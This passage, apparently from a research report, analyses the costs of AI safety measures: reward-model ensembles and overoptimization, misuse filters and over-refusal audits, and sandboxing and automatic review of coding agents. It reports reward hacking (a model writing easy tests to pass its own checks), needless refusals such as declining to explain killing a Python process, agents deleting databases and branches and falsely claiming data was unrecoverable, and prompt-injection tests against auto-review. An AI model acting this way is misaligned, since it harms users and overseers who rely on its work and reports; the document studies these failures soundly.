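Five reward models need five training runs, although they can all learn from the same human comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues found it most useful to pretrain each model separately, but this would also multiply the cost of pretraining, which is much larger. A developer might avoid that cost by starting from existing models made by different organizations, if those models differ enough.

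The compute needed for scoring depends on the size of the reward models. If each reward model is as large as the language model, scoring an answer takes about as much compute as writing it, so using five reward models instead of one triples the total compute for best-of-N. If each is a tenth of that size, the total rises by 36%.

If a forward pass takes two units of compute and a backward pass takes four, then in reinforcement learning, generating an answer takes two units, checking it against the starting model takes two, and training on it takes six. Scoring the answer with one reward model of the same size brings the total to 12 units, and scoring it with five brings the total to 20, an increase of two-thirds. These totals leave out the extra network that some algorithms use to predict rewards. Including it would make the percentage increase smaller. An ensemble used only during training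 doesn't delay responses to users.

An ensemble of language models generates text more slowly than a single model. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) split the preference data into two or three parts and train a small add-on to the language model on each part. The system then favours text that every version of the model gives a high probability. Training takes no more data than ordinary DPO, but each new token requires a calculation from every version.

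With ordinary DPO, quality rose during the first few passes through the data and then fell sharply, while the ensemble's quality rose and stayed high. At its best point, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of the ensemble beat the starting model in 76% of comparisons, against 71% and 70% for two other cautious forms of DPO. Using too many members worsened results on two of the models because each member had too little training data. The method doesn't produce a single trained model, so Barla and colleagues recommend it only as the last step of training.

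### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* replaces the ensemble with one reward model and a small second network that learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions tend to be wrong on unusual answers, and the size of the error serves as the penalty. Training this network requires prompts and sampled answers but no further human judgements.

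The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and an older open reward model called OASST. The second network learned only from GSM8K training problems. The other two test sets were MATH-500, which contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard, a varied collection of reasoning tasks. The table gives the accuracy at the best number of samples, then at 512 samples.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
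|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points at 512 samples. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is relative, and compares the penalty's best result with the reward model's result at 512. A developer who already knew the best number of samples would gain 3.3 points from the penalty. That is still a clear improvement, so the penalty is a net benefit in this setting even if proxy failure stays statistical. Accuracy with the penalty ends 1.5 points below its peak, which doesn't quite match the paper's claim that it keeps rising with the number of samples.

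The extra computation is modest. Each answer needs two more forward passes, one through the second network and one through part of the reward model, and they can run in parallel with the ordinary scoring. With a 3-billion-parameter language model and a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model, even two full-sized passes would add only a third to the compute per answer. Drawing 512 answers instead of one adds far more.

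The researchers also varied the weight of the penalty on GSM8K, from 0 (reward model only) to 1 (penalty only).

| Weight of penalty | Best accuracy | Accuracy at 512 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 1 | 81.3% | 79.8% |

Too much caution did little harm here. Ignoring the reward model lowered performance by about one point, while ignoring the penalty lowered it by nearly ten at 512 samples. But the best weight depends on how good the reward model is. On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, combining the reward model's score with the penalty led to worse choices than using the penalty alone. The penalty would probably help less with a stronger reward model. Reward models this misleading were rare in Gui and colleagues' tests.

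Part of the benefit may also come from better formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the required final line first among 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. Accuracy on BigBench-Hard was 1.7%, so low that many of the chosen answers probably had no readable final result. A program that discards such answers would be simpler than a second network and would be enough against errors that don't adapt to it.

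*From Curiosity to Caution* presents the penalty as an alternative to a more general restriction. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues proposed limiting how far the distribution of selected answers may move from the distribution of sampled ones. They proved that drawing more samples won't lower quality under this method. According to *From Curiosity to Caution*, the method is too conservative in practice because it penalizes all unusual answers equally, including good ones, and it rarely beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Block is an author of both papers, so he is criticizing his own earlier work. But the main results table doesn't include the earlier method, and the new penalty has no comparable guarantee outside a simplified linear setting.

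Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, criticize KL penalties on similar grounds. They train the reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict human preferences. Then, instead of limiting changes token by token, they penalize answers whose internal representations are far from those of the starting model's answers.

### Can caution make reward hacking worse?

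In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that more conservative initial training can worsen later reward hacking. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three levels of conservatism, where a higher level keeps the model closer to its starting point. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three reward models and measured true performance on GSM8K. Their measure of reward-hacking damage was 31.1 at the lowest level, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest.

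Three settings provide very little evidence of a trend. If conservatism had no effect, three results would come out in increasing order one time in six, so the claimed significance level of 5% can't be right. The researchers recommend a best level of conservatism using a curve with three adjustable constants, so it can pass exactly through any three suitable points.

The damage measure is also unstable. It divides the proxy reward and the true reward by their starting values, subtracts the scaled true reward from the scaled proxy reward, and adds up the positive differences. A starting value near zero can make the difference enormous. For the least conservative model, it swung to about minus 3 million, and the measure excluded those swings because they were negative. Sahoo and colleagues read a negative difference as a proxy that overestimates true performance, but by their definition it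 means the proxy rose less than true performance did.

Their explanation is that conservative training makes a model's answers less varied and pushes them away from the reward models' training data, into regions where the reward models disagree and training can exploit them. But the measured variety of answers was almost identical at all three levels of conservatism, and the most conservative model's answers were closest to the reward models' training data, as conventional theory predicts. Only the disagreement among the reward models fits the explanation, since it rose with conservatism. The proof in the appendix also shows that variety increases with conservatism, which is the opposite of the proposition it is meant to support.

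The second stage of training also used a KL penalty whose weight increased with the level of conservatism. At a given amount of drift, the penalty in the most conservative run was nearly eight times as large as in the least conservative one. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of cautious early training from that of a larger penalty later, and it gives little reason to expect more caution to cause more reward hacking.

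### Deciding when to stop

Early stopping is the cheapest conservative method because it saves compute. The difficulty lies in finding the right moment without access to true quality.

Jacek Karwowski and colleagues gave a rule with a proof in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They describe a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The proxy reward and the true reward are two directions in the space of possible policies. Training at first moves roughly in the proxy's direction. When it reaches the edge of the space, it has to move along that edge, and a step that still raises the proxy reward may lower the true reward.

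Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the proxy reward's direction and the true reward's direction is at most θ. The true reward can't fall while each training step stays within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction, so training stops when a step leaves that range. If θ is 30°, training stops when a step is more than 60° from the proxy's direction.

The stopping rule protects against the worst true reward consistent with the angle θ, but it gives up reward that the model could still have gained. If the proxy's error points in a random direction unrelated to the path of training, each step that raises the proxy still raises the expected true reward, so stopping early loses true reward on average. The rule also requires a reliable limit on θ, which a developer can obtain only from information about the true reward.

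Barla and colleagues found that stopping DPO when its error on held-out comparisons was lowest gave a worse model than stopping at some other points in training would have. That error measures how well the model ranks existing answers, not the quality of the new answers it writes, which is what users care about.

Miao and colleagues found that answers which exploit the reward model tend to be outliers in its internal representation, so they propose tracking the share of outliers during training. An answer counts as an outlier if it is so far from the starting model's answers that chance would produce it less than 1% of the time. If the starting model's answers follow a bell curve, as the method assumes, the share should be about 1% before anything goes wrong, and a clear rise suggests that training should stop. The method needs no new human labels, but good new behaviour can also look unusual.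 Occasional human comparisons would show whether quality had fallen.

### Repairing the proxy

A developer who stops early accepts the reward model's faults. The alternative is to find and correct them.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Alexander Bukharin and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a language model to find poor, unusual answers that a reward model scores highly. They then add those answers to the reward model's training data as bad examples. The search found faults even in a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Language models trained with the retrained reward models improved more stably and ended up better than those trained with ordinary ones.

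Unlike training a classifier against gibberish suffixes, searching for a reward model's faults and retraining it to fix them is useful even without an adversary, because ordinary reinforcement learning could find the same faults by accident. It requires an additional reinforcement-learning run for the search and another round of reward-model training, both repeated if the new model has new faults. *From Curiosity to Caution* objects to repairs in general because nobody can list every way to exploit a reward model. This objection matters less for chance errors, since a developer only has to fix the faults that the planned amount of optimization would reach.

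Fresh human labels correct the proxy in a more direct way. The developer trains the language model for a while, collects judgements of its new answers, retrains the reward model and continues. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by dividing the same total distance d into k rounds. If the constants in their curve stay the same in every round, the final gold score increases by

βd log k.

Under that assumption, each round could also add the same peak gain as the first, so ten rounds could give ten times the gain. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

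In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Lorenz Wolf and colleagues tested repeated rounds of RLHF using simulated human preferences. Overoptimization became less severe as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but each round brought a smaller improvement than the one before. Restarting from the original language model each round was the most reliable approach, though it limited how far the model could improve. Models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

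The main cost is human labour, which supports the argument that weak robustness under the benign premise only means buying more labels. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Quadrupling the data improved results substantially, but making four passes through the same data did not. Aouad and colleagues derived slow growth, but their result doesn't settle how many labels repeated rounds would need, because their theorem assumes that the developer chooses all comparisons in advance. In repeated rounds, new labels concentrate on the current model's answers, where the old reward model is most likely to be wrong.

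### Rewarding one step at a time

Tasks with several steps allow another kind of failure, in which an early action makes a later reward easier to earn. *MONA* (Farquhar et al., 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", studied this failure. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended on passing its own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were too easy, and the measured reward rose while the programs became less correct.

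MONA trains each step only on its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of whether the step looks useful for the future. Rewards from later steps don't affect how earlier steps are trained, so the model gains nothing by writing easy tests unless the overseer approves of them. In the experiments, this prevented the multi-step failures without requiring the overseer to recognize them.

This matters even if proxy failure stays statistical, because ordinary training can reinforce easy tests that happened to precede high rewards, without the model representing how its grader works. But MONA doesn't fix faults in the reward for a single step, so it can't replace a better reward model.

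This method requires a judgement of each step, so a 20-step task needs 20 judgements instead of one final grade, although another AI model can supply them. More importantly, the trained system can't learn a useful long-term strategy if the overseer doesn't see the value of its early steps. That loss should be small for routine programming, where an experienced reviewer can usually tell whether a step is sensible. It could be large in a game or a research project where the best plans look pointless at first. In those tasks, a developer who expects only chance errors might prefer to reward final results and check a sample of them by hand.

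## Measured costs of filters and refusals in released models

To stop a released model from helping people do harm, a developer can train it to refuse or place filters around it. Refusal training adds nothing to the cost of running the model, but a filter does because it has to check every conversation. Both block some harmless requests.

### Filters beside the model

An input classifier scores how likely the user's message is to be harmful, and the system blocks the message if the score passes a threshold. Otherwise the model starts to answer. An output classifier updates its own score with each new token and stops the answer if that score gets too high. Checking the answer as the model writes it limits the delay, because the system doesn't have to hold back a finished answer.

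*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of a set of filters from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The filters take their name from a "constitution", the written rules that define allowed and forbidden content. A language model generates training examples from these rules, and the researchers fine-tune other language models on the examples as classifiers. They measured the costs of a version that covered only chemical weapons. It used two classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

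*Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's announcement of the work, reports that the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is 19 more refusals, and the increase was not statistically significant. But a filter can only add refusals, so the true increase isn't zero. If the filters caused all 19, it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

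Sharma and colleagues estimated that the filters also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, based on Anthropic's prices for input and output tokens. The average request had 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens, so 97% of the text that the classifiers read was input. The percentage increase in cost would be smaller for a service with short questions and long answers, because output tokens cost more than input tokens.

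The refusal rate is partly the developer's choice. Sharma and colleagues set their filters' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible while adding at most 0.5 percentage points of refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. They allowed up to 5% on two harder sets of prompts. An earlier prototype, which covered more kinds of weapons and put robustness first, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Human testers attacked only that prototype. In automated tests on a prepared set of jailbreak attempts, the model blocked more than 95% with the later version of the filters, compared with 14% without filters.

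### What the 3.5% refers to

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a compute overhead of 3.5% for the successor. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 23.7%, which is relative to the compute used to run the guarded model, because the 3.5% is relative to the compute used by the previous generation of filters.

If the older filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, then 3.5% of that increase is about 0.8% of the running cost. This conversion is rough because the older system in the 2026 comparison used a different output classifier and guarded a different model. The result is close to the figure in Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which puts the additional compute at about 1%. The fair comparison is therefore between 23.7% and about 1%.

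The researchers first replaced the input and output classifiers with one classifier that judges each answer together with the question. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, and in the final design they replaced that smaller classifier with a linear probe. In the table, a serious failure is an attack that got harmful detail on more than five of the testers' target questions.

| System | Compute (older filters = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious failures per million test queries |
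|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One filter that reads both | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small filter, then large filter | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then large filter | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The final system would have refused 0.05% of traffic during a month of shadow deployment, in which the filter scores real conversations without affecting users. Some of those requests were presumably harmful, so the share of harmless requests refused is lower. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their own table gives 0.073% for the older design. Compared with 0.073%, refusals fell by about a third. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

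The gain in robustness is less certain than the saving in compute. Testers found one serious failure of the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the older system's failure rate, they would have expected 3.7 serious failures and had about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

### Why two stages cost less

Suppose that the large filter costs one unit per conversation. Checking 1,000 conversations then costs 1,000 units. In the first two-stage design, the small filter costs about a third of a unit and passes roughly 10% of conversations to the large one. The total is

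1,000 × 1/3 + 100 × 1 = 433 units,

of which the first stage accounts for 77%. Passing on fewer conversations would save little, because the total can't fall below the 333 units that the first stage costs.

The linear probe removes most of that computation. It multiplies numbers the guarded model has already computed by learned weights and adds up the results. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the large filter, so 1,000 conversations need roughly 55 units, about an eighth of the earlier total. The researchers report the same eightfold reduction for the real system.

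A false alarm in the first stage only triggers a second check, so the developer can make that stage very sensitive. The system sends about 110 conversations to the second check for every one it refuses. However, a harmful conversation that the probe misses never reaches the large filter. The cascade accounts for only part of the total saving, because a newer large filter and a more efficient pipeline had already cut the cost to a third.

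### The cost to chemists

The filters block a much larger share of work that resembles their targets. Sharma and colleagues tested the 2025 version on 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. The model refused 3.6% of them, and the filters blocked another 3.4%. If each conversation independently carries that 3.4% risk, a chemist who has 20 such conversations has an even chance of the filters blocking at least one.

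The filters blocked harder chemistry questions more often, stopping 1.5% of those in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, so developers can avoid some of these refusals by using more compute.

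The probe uses less compute than the separate classifiers but may cause more refusals of legitimate scientific requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that it flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifiers did, but they give no figure for the difference. Their average refusal rate of 0.05% over all traffic would barely change even if refusals rose sharply among the few users who do advanced chemistry.

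### Refusals and safety across 21 models

Models' own refusals vary far more than those of Anthropic's filters. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open-weight models. They measured the over-refusal rate (the share of harmless prompts a model refuses) and the harmful compliance rate (the share of harmful prompts it answers unsafely). Their main comparison uses OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts are designed to look dangerous, so its over-refusal rates are probably much higher than those in ordinary use.

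| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Hasan and Biswas report over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%, although their detailed results list a Mistral model at 0.04%. The correlation between over-refusal and answering harmful requests was −0.032. They conclude that a model's tendency to refuse is almost no help in predicting whether it will answer harmful requests.

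That conclusion depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model that did badly on both measures. Without it, the correlation in the detailed results is about −0.38, meaning that models which refused more tended to answer fewer harmful prompts. Chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about 9% of the time, so the audit is compatible with either a moderate trade-off or none. Measurement error also pushes correlations towards zero. Two language models judged the answers, and their estimates correlated at 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance.

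The individual results are better evidence against the claim that a model must refuse harmless prompts to be safe. The 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 refused 0.17% and 0.32% of the harmless prompts and gave no unsafe answers to the harmful ones. The confidence intervals imply that the test used about 650 harmful prompts, so the true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as 0.5%. Airavata is evidence that a model can refuse often and still be unsafe.

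A comparison across models can't show what would happen if one developer made one model refuse less. Suppose a weak model can either refuse 10% of harmless requests and answer 10% of harmful ones, or refuse 20% and answer 5%. A stronger model might either refuse 1% and answer 1%, or refuse 2% and answer 0.5%. Each developer faces a trade-off, but across all four settings, refusing more harmless requests tends to go with answering more harmful ones, because the stronger model does better on both measures.

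Two of the audited models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, come closer to a controlled comparison because they have the same developer and size. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 3.67% of the harmless prompts, a third of Llama-3-8B's rate. Its harmful compliance was 0.46%, compared with 0.30% for Llama-3-8B, a difference well within the margin of error. The two models may differ in other ways, but Coalson and Hong also recovered most of a single model's lost usefulness by giving more weight to harmless examples in training.

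The audit used fixed prompts. An attacker who rewrites a request until it works is a harder test, and refusals may still be necessary against one. In the CHASE experiment, the defender trained against such rewrites refused more than half of its harmless test prompts.

As with chemistry, the refusal rate for one subject can be higher than the average. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people. In one of the audit's examples, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

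### Differences between languages

The cost can also vary by language. *Who Pays More for Safety?* compares four models with copies whose weights were edited to remove the internal direction that produces refusals. Comparing each model with its own copy separates the effect of safety training from the model's general weakness in some languages. A judge model read pairs of answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The study defines the safety cost as the edited copy's win rate, so 50% means the two versions were equally helpful.

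| Model | Safety cost in English | Average in the other five languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4% | 39.3% | +10.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 |

The study concludes that users of languages other than English consistently bear a higher cost. Its averages support this for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, but Llama-3.3 shows almost no difference and Qwen3 shows the opposite. The study attributes Qwen3's result to safety training that often doesn't take effect outside English, which leaves users of other languages with lower costs but also less protection.

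For Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, the judge preferred the safety-trained version on average in every group of languages, so the word "cost" can also be misleading here. Removing refusals seems to damage other abilities, and the edited Gemma-3 scored almost four points lower on general multilingual tests. The win rates therefore probably understate the drawbacks of safety training, and the differences between languages are more informative than the win rates themselves.

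Several checks suggest that safety behaviour explains part of the gap. On ordinary prompts that shouldn't trigger safety behaviour, Gemma-3's gap fell from 19.3 points to 6.2 and Qwen2.5's disappeared, so about a third of Gemma-3's gap may come from the editing or some other general difference. Comparing only answers of similar length reduced the gap to 13.3 points for Gemma-3 and 8.0 for Qwen2.5.

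Outright refusals account for part of the loss of usefulness. On the hardest prompts, Gemma-3 refused 22% of harmless requests in English and 53% in Vietnamese, while its edited copy refused none in either language. Refusals explained much less of the loss on easier prompts. When both versions answered, the judge usually preferred the one that gave more usable or more complete information, a difference that counting refusals would miss.

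The researchers also trained two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model from the same starting point, which avoids editing a model. Both copies learned from 60,000 ordinary examples in several languages. One then received 20,000 more ordinary examples, and the other 20,000 safety examples in English. The copy without safety data won 57.9% of comparisons in English but only 41.6% on average in four other languages. In this case the cost fell on English speakers.

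### Which threat the costs answer

The Claude filters are meant to stop people who want help with weapons. Developers have to make the filters robust because such people search for ways around them, and those people would still exist if AI proxy failure stayed statistical. Developers would therefore have almost the same reason to use the filters, and the same is true of most refusal training. The case for approval steps and isolation for agents would weaken more, because those measures also guard against an AI system's own aims. Refusal training cut Gemma-3's rate of unsafe answers to English jailbreak prompts to 5%, compared with 84% for the edited copy.

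A small part of the burden of running filters could count as protection against adversarial AI. Sharma and colleagues mention that developers could rewrite the filters' rules to detect misaligned behaviour by the model itself. With a probe as the first stage, this could take very little extra compute, but each added category would cause more false alarms.

Whether a misuse filter is worth paying for depends on its cost and on what the model can do. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on running its models and misuse could cause a $100 billion disaster. Leaving aside blocked legitimate work, a filter that adds 1% to that spending pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by one in 10,000. A filter that adds 23.7% would have to lower it by about one in 420.

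Some refusals protect nobody, whether or not AI proxy failure stays statistical. For example, Llama-2 refused to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program.

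## Measured costs of restricting what AI agents may do alone

An AI agent can delete files or send emails, so its mistakes can do damage before anyone reads its output. Developers can limit that damage by requiring a person's approval before certain actions, or by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the operating system blocks access to most files and to the network. They can also limit the agent's permissions, for example by giving it a password that lets it read a database but not change it. They can review the work afterwards, or delay training and deployment until they trust the system more. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combines a sandbox, which limits what the agent can do, with an approval policy, which determines when it has to ask.

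### An hour of waiting

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions to finish a task, 10% of them need approval, and each approval takes three minutes. The 20 approvals add an hour. If 2% of the actions need approval, the approvals add 12 minutes.

Most of that time is waiting. If a person takes ten seconds to read each request, 20 requests take just over three minutes of their attention, and someone who supervises several agents can work on something else in between. The delay matters more when nobody is there. If 2% of actions trigger a request, fewer than one task in 50 would reach 200 actions without one, so an agent left to work overnight would almost certainly be waiting for a reply by morning.

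*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 of them within its sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted the user for approval. If each interruption lasts three minutes, that rate adds 43 minutes to a 200-action task. Without the sandbox, many more of the actions would have needed approval.

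Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing its coding agent, Claude Code, cut permission requests by 84% in internal use, which would reduce the hour in the example to about ten minutes. The sandbox lets the agent change files only in its working directory and connect only to approved servers. It needs both limits because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secrets it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could break out of the sandbox.

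A sandbox saves time compared with asking about every action, but it takes work to build and sometimes blocks useful actions that full access would allow. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes how OpenAI rejected three existing Windows isolation tools and then replaced its own first prototype. The prototype blocked the network mainly through settings that programs could ignore, so malicious code could get round it, as could ordinary programs that managed their own connections. The stronger version, which needs administrator rights to set up, is therefore useful even if no program is trying to escape.

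### What people approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That doesn't prove they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work, so they seem to give plans more thought.

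Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so the experiment probably understates how careful people are with their own files. Having little to lose does not explain the decline during a session as easily.

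Many users eventually stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users. They appear to have replaced approving each action with watching the agent, which takes less time but can be too late to stop a command that runs instantly.

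### Automatic approval

A second AI model can judge risky actions in place of the user. In the OpenAI snapshot, the reviewing agent approved 713 of the 720 actions that went outside the sandbox. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask after the other three. At that rate, about 94% of 200-action tasks would finish without stopping for a person. The reviewing agent adds some delay and compute, but Trębacz and colleagues give no figures for either. A customer complained in a forum post, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, that these reviews took far more turns than the models the team had chosen. Reviews may be shorter than ordinary turns, so the complaint doesn't show how much compute they used.

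Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a similar system. A fast filter checks each action that the standard rules don't already allow. The actions it flags go to a slower check, in which the model reasons before deciding. The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

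The filter alone would have missed 6.6% of dangerous actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in 10,000 actions the filter alone would catch about one more dangerous action than the full system and wrongly block about 800 more harmless ones. After a wrong block, the agent usually only has to retry, because it receives the reason and looks for another way. Even so, using the filter alone would be worthwhile only if missing a dangerous action were as bad as several hundred retries.

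The classifier doesn't see the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. This looks like a precaution against an adversarial AI. Anthropic also found that including the explanations and the output of the agent's tools made the classifier worse at spotting overeager actions, so hiding them is worthwhile even if the agent never tries to persuade anyone.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports much worse results from an outside test, which used 128 scenarios that varied how much damage an action could do. Auto mode let through 81% of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 20% of 111 that didn't. The classifier never checks some kinds of action, such as edits to project files, but it also missed 70% of the unauthorized actions of the kinds it does check. The account is second-hand and an AI model did most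 of the grading, so the exact figures may not be reliable. Still, a classifier that stops 89% of obviously dangerous commands may do far worse when the danger depends on what the user meant.

Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. This figure doesn't measure how much manual approval reduces output, because customers chose the mode themselves, and those with the most work for an agent had the most reason to switch.

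### Protection against human attackers

Automatic approval also guards against people who hide instructions for agents in web pages or files. Anthropic commissioned a test with 72 such attacks, each repeated ten times. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without approval checks, so auto mode could add little protection. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was more vulnerable, and its automatic reviewer cut the success rate from 19% to 6%. The attackers had tuned their attacks to an older Claude model, so the test doesn't show how well either system would resist attacks designed for it.

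These systems keep most of their value if AI proxy failure stays statistical. Anthropic tuned its classifier to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, and Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI's system does not protect against a model that hides its intentions.

### Accidents and what would have stopped them

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database during a code freeze. He had told the agent not to change anything, but nothing enforced the instruction. The agent made the accident worse by wrongly claiming that the data couldn't be restored, but it didn't need to deceive anyone or model an evaluator to delete the database. An agent without write access to the live database could not have deleted it, and Replit afterwards separated development databases from live ones.

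*Claude Code Sandboxing*, a post by the consultancy Develeap, describes another case in which approval failed. A user asked Claude to tidy an old code repository and approved a command that deleted the user's entire home directory. Anthropic's internal incident log contains further examples, and the company's classifier has blocked others before they did damage.

| What the agent did or tried to do | Restriction that would stop it |
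|---|---|
| Deleted a live database during a code freeze | No write access to live data |
| Deleted a home directory with an approved command | File isolation |
| Deleted shared code branches after misreading a request | Permission to change only its own branch |
| Uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster | Keeping the token outside the sandbox |
| Tried to post an internal report on a public site | Network isolation |
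| Tried to end processes across about 2,000 containers | Permission to stop only its own jobs |

Fixed access limits would have been enough in every row. They take effort to set up and cause delay when a task needs wider access, but they don't require anyone to judge each command, and they work as well on the hundredth action as on the first. The hard cases are when an agent legitimately needs the access it then misuses, such as an agent whose job is to delete old branches.

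### When a review pays

Whether approval is worth its price depends on how much the errors would cost. Suppose that a review costs $2, an action is wrong with probability p, and the review catches a share r of the errors. The review pays if an error would cost more than

$2 / (p × r).

If one action in 1,000 is an error and reviewers catch 80% of errors, review pays for itself when an error costs more than $2,500. If reviewers caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, that threshold would be about $14,700. An automatic check that cost two cents per action and caught 89% of errors would have a threshold of about $22, not counting the cost of actions it wrongly blocked.

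The $2 could buy three minutes from a reviewer paid $40 an hour, but a shorter review may be better. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with time. If three minutes of review catch 80% of errors, the first minute catches 42%. A one-minute review is then worth its cost if an error would cost more than about $1,600, and extending it to three minutes is worthwhile only above about $3,500.

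As agents make fewer errors, each review prevents less damage. In Lijo's example, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error and ten minutes to repair it, while a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that rate, reviewers who respond sensibly to a better model check less, so they save time but the same share of work goes out with errors.

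This calculation requires the reviewer to know the error rate. Lijo tested what happens when the reviewer is given the wrong rate by having one AI model check financial briefs that another had written. When the prompt gave an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it gave the true rate. Wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs, up from none. The experiment involved a single AI reviewer and provides little direct evidence about people, but someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands may also underestimate the error rate.

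### When reviewers can't keep up

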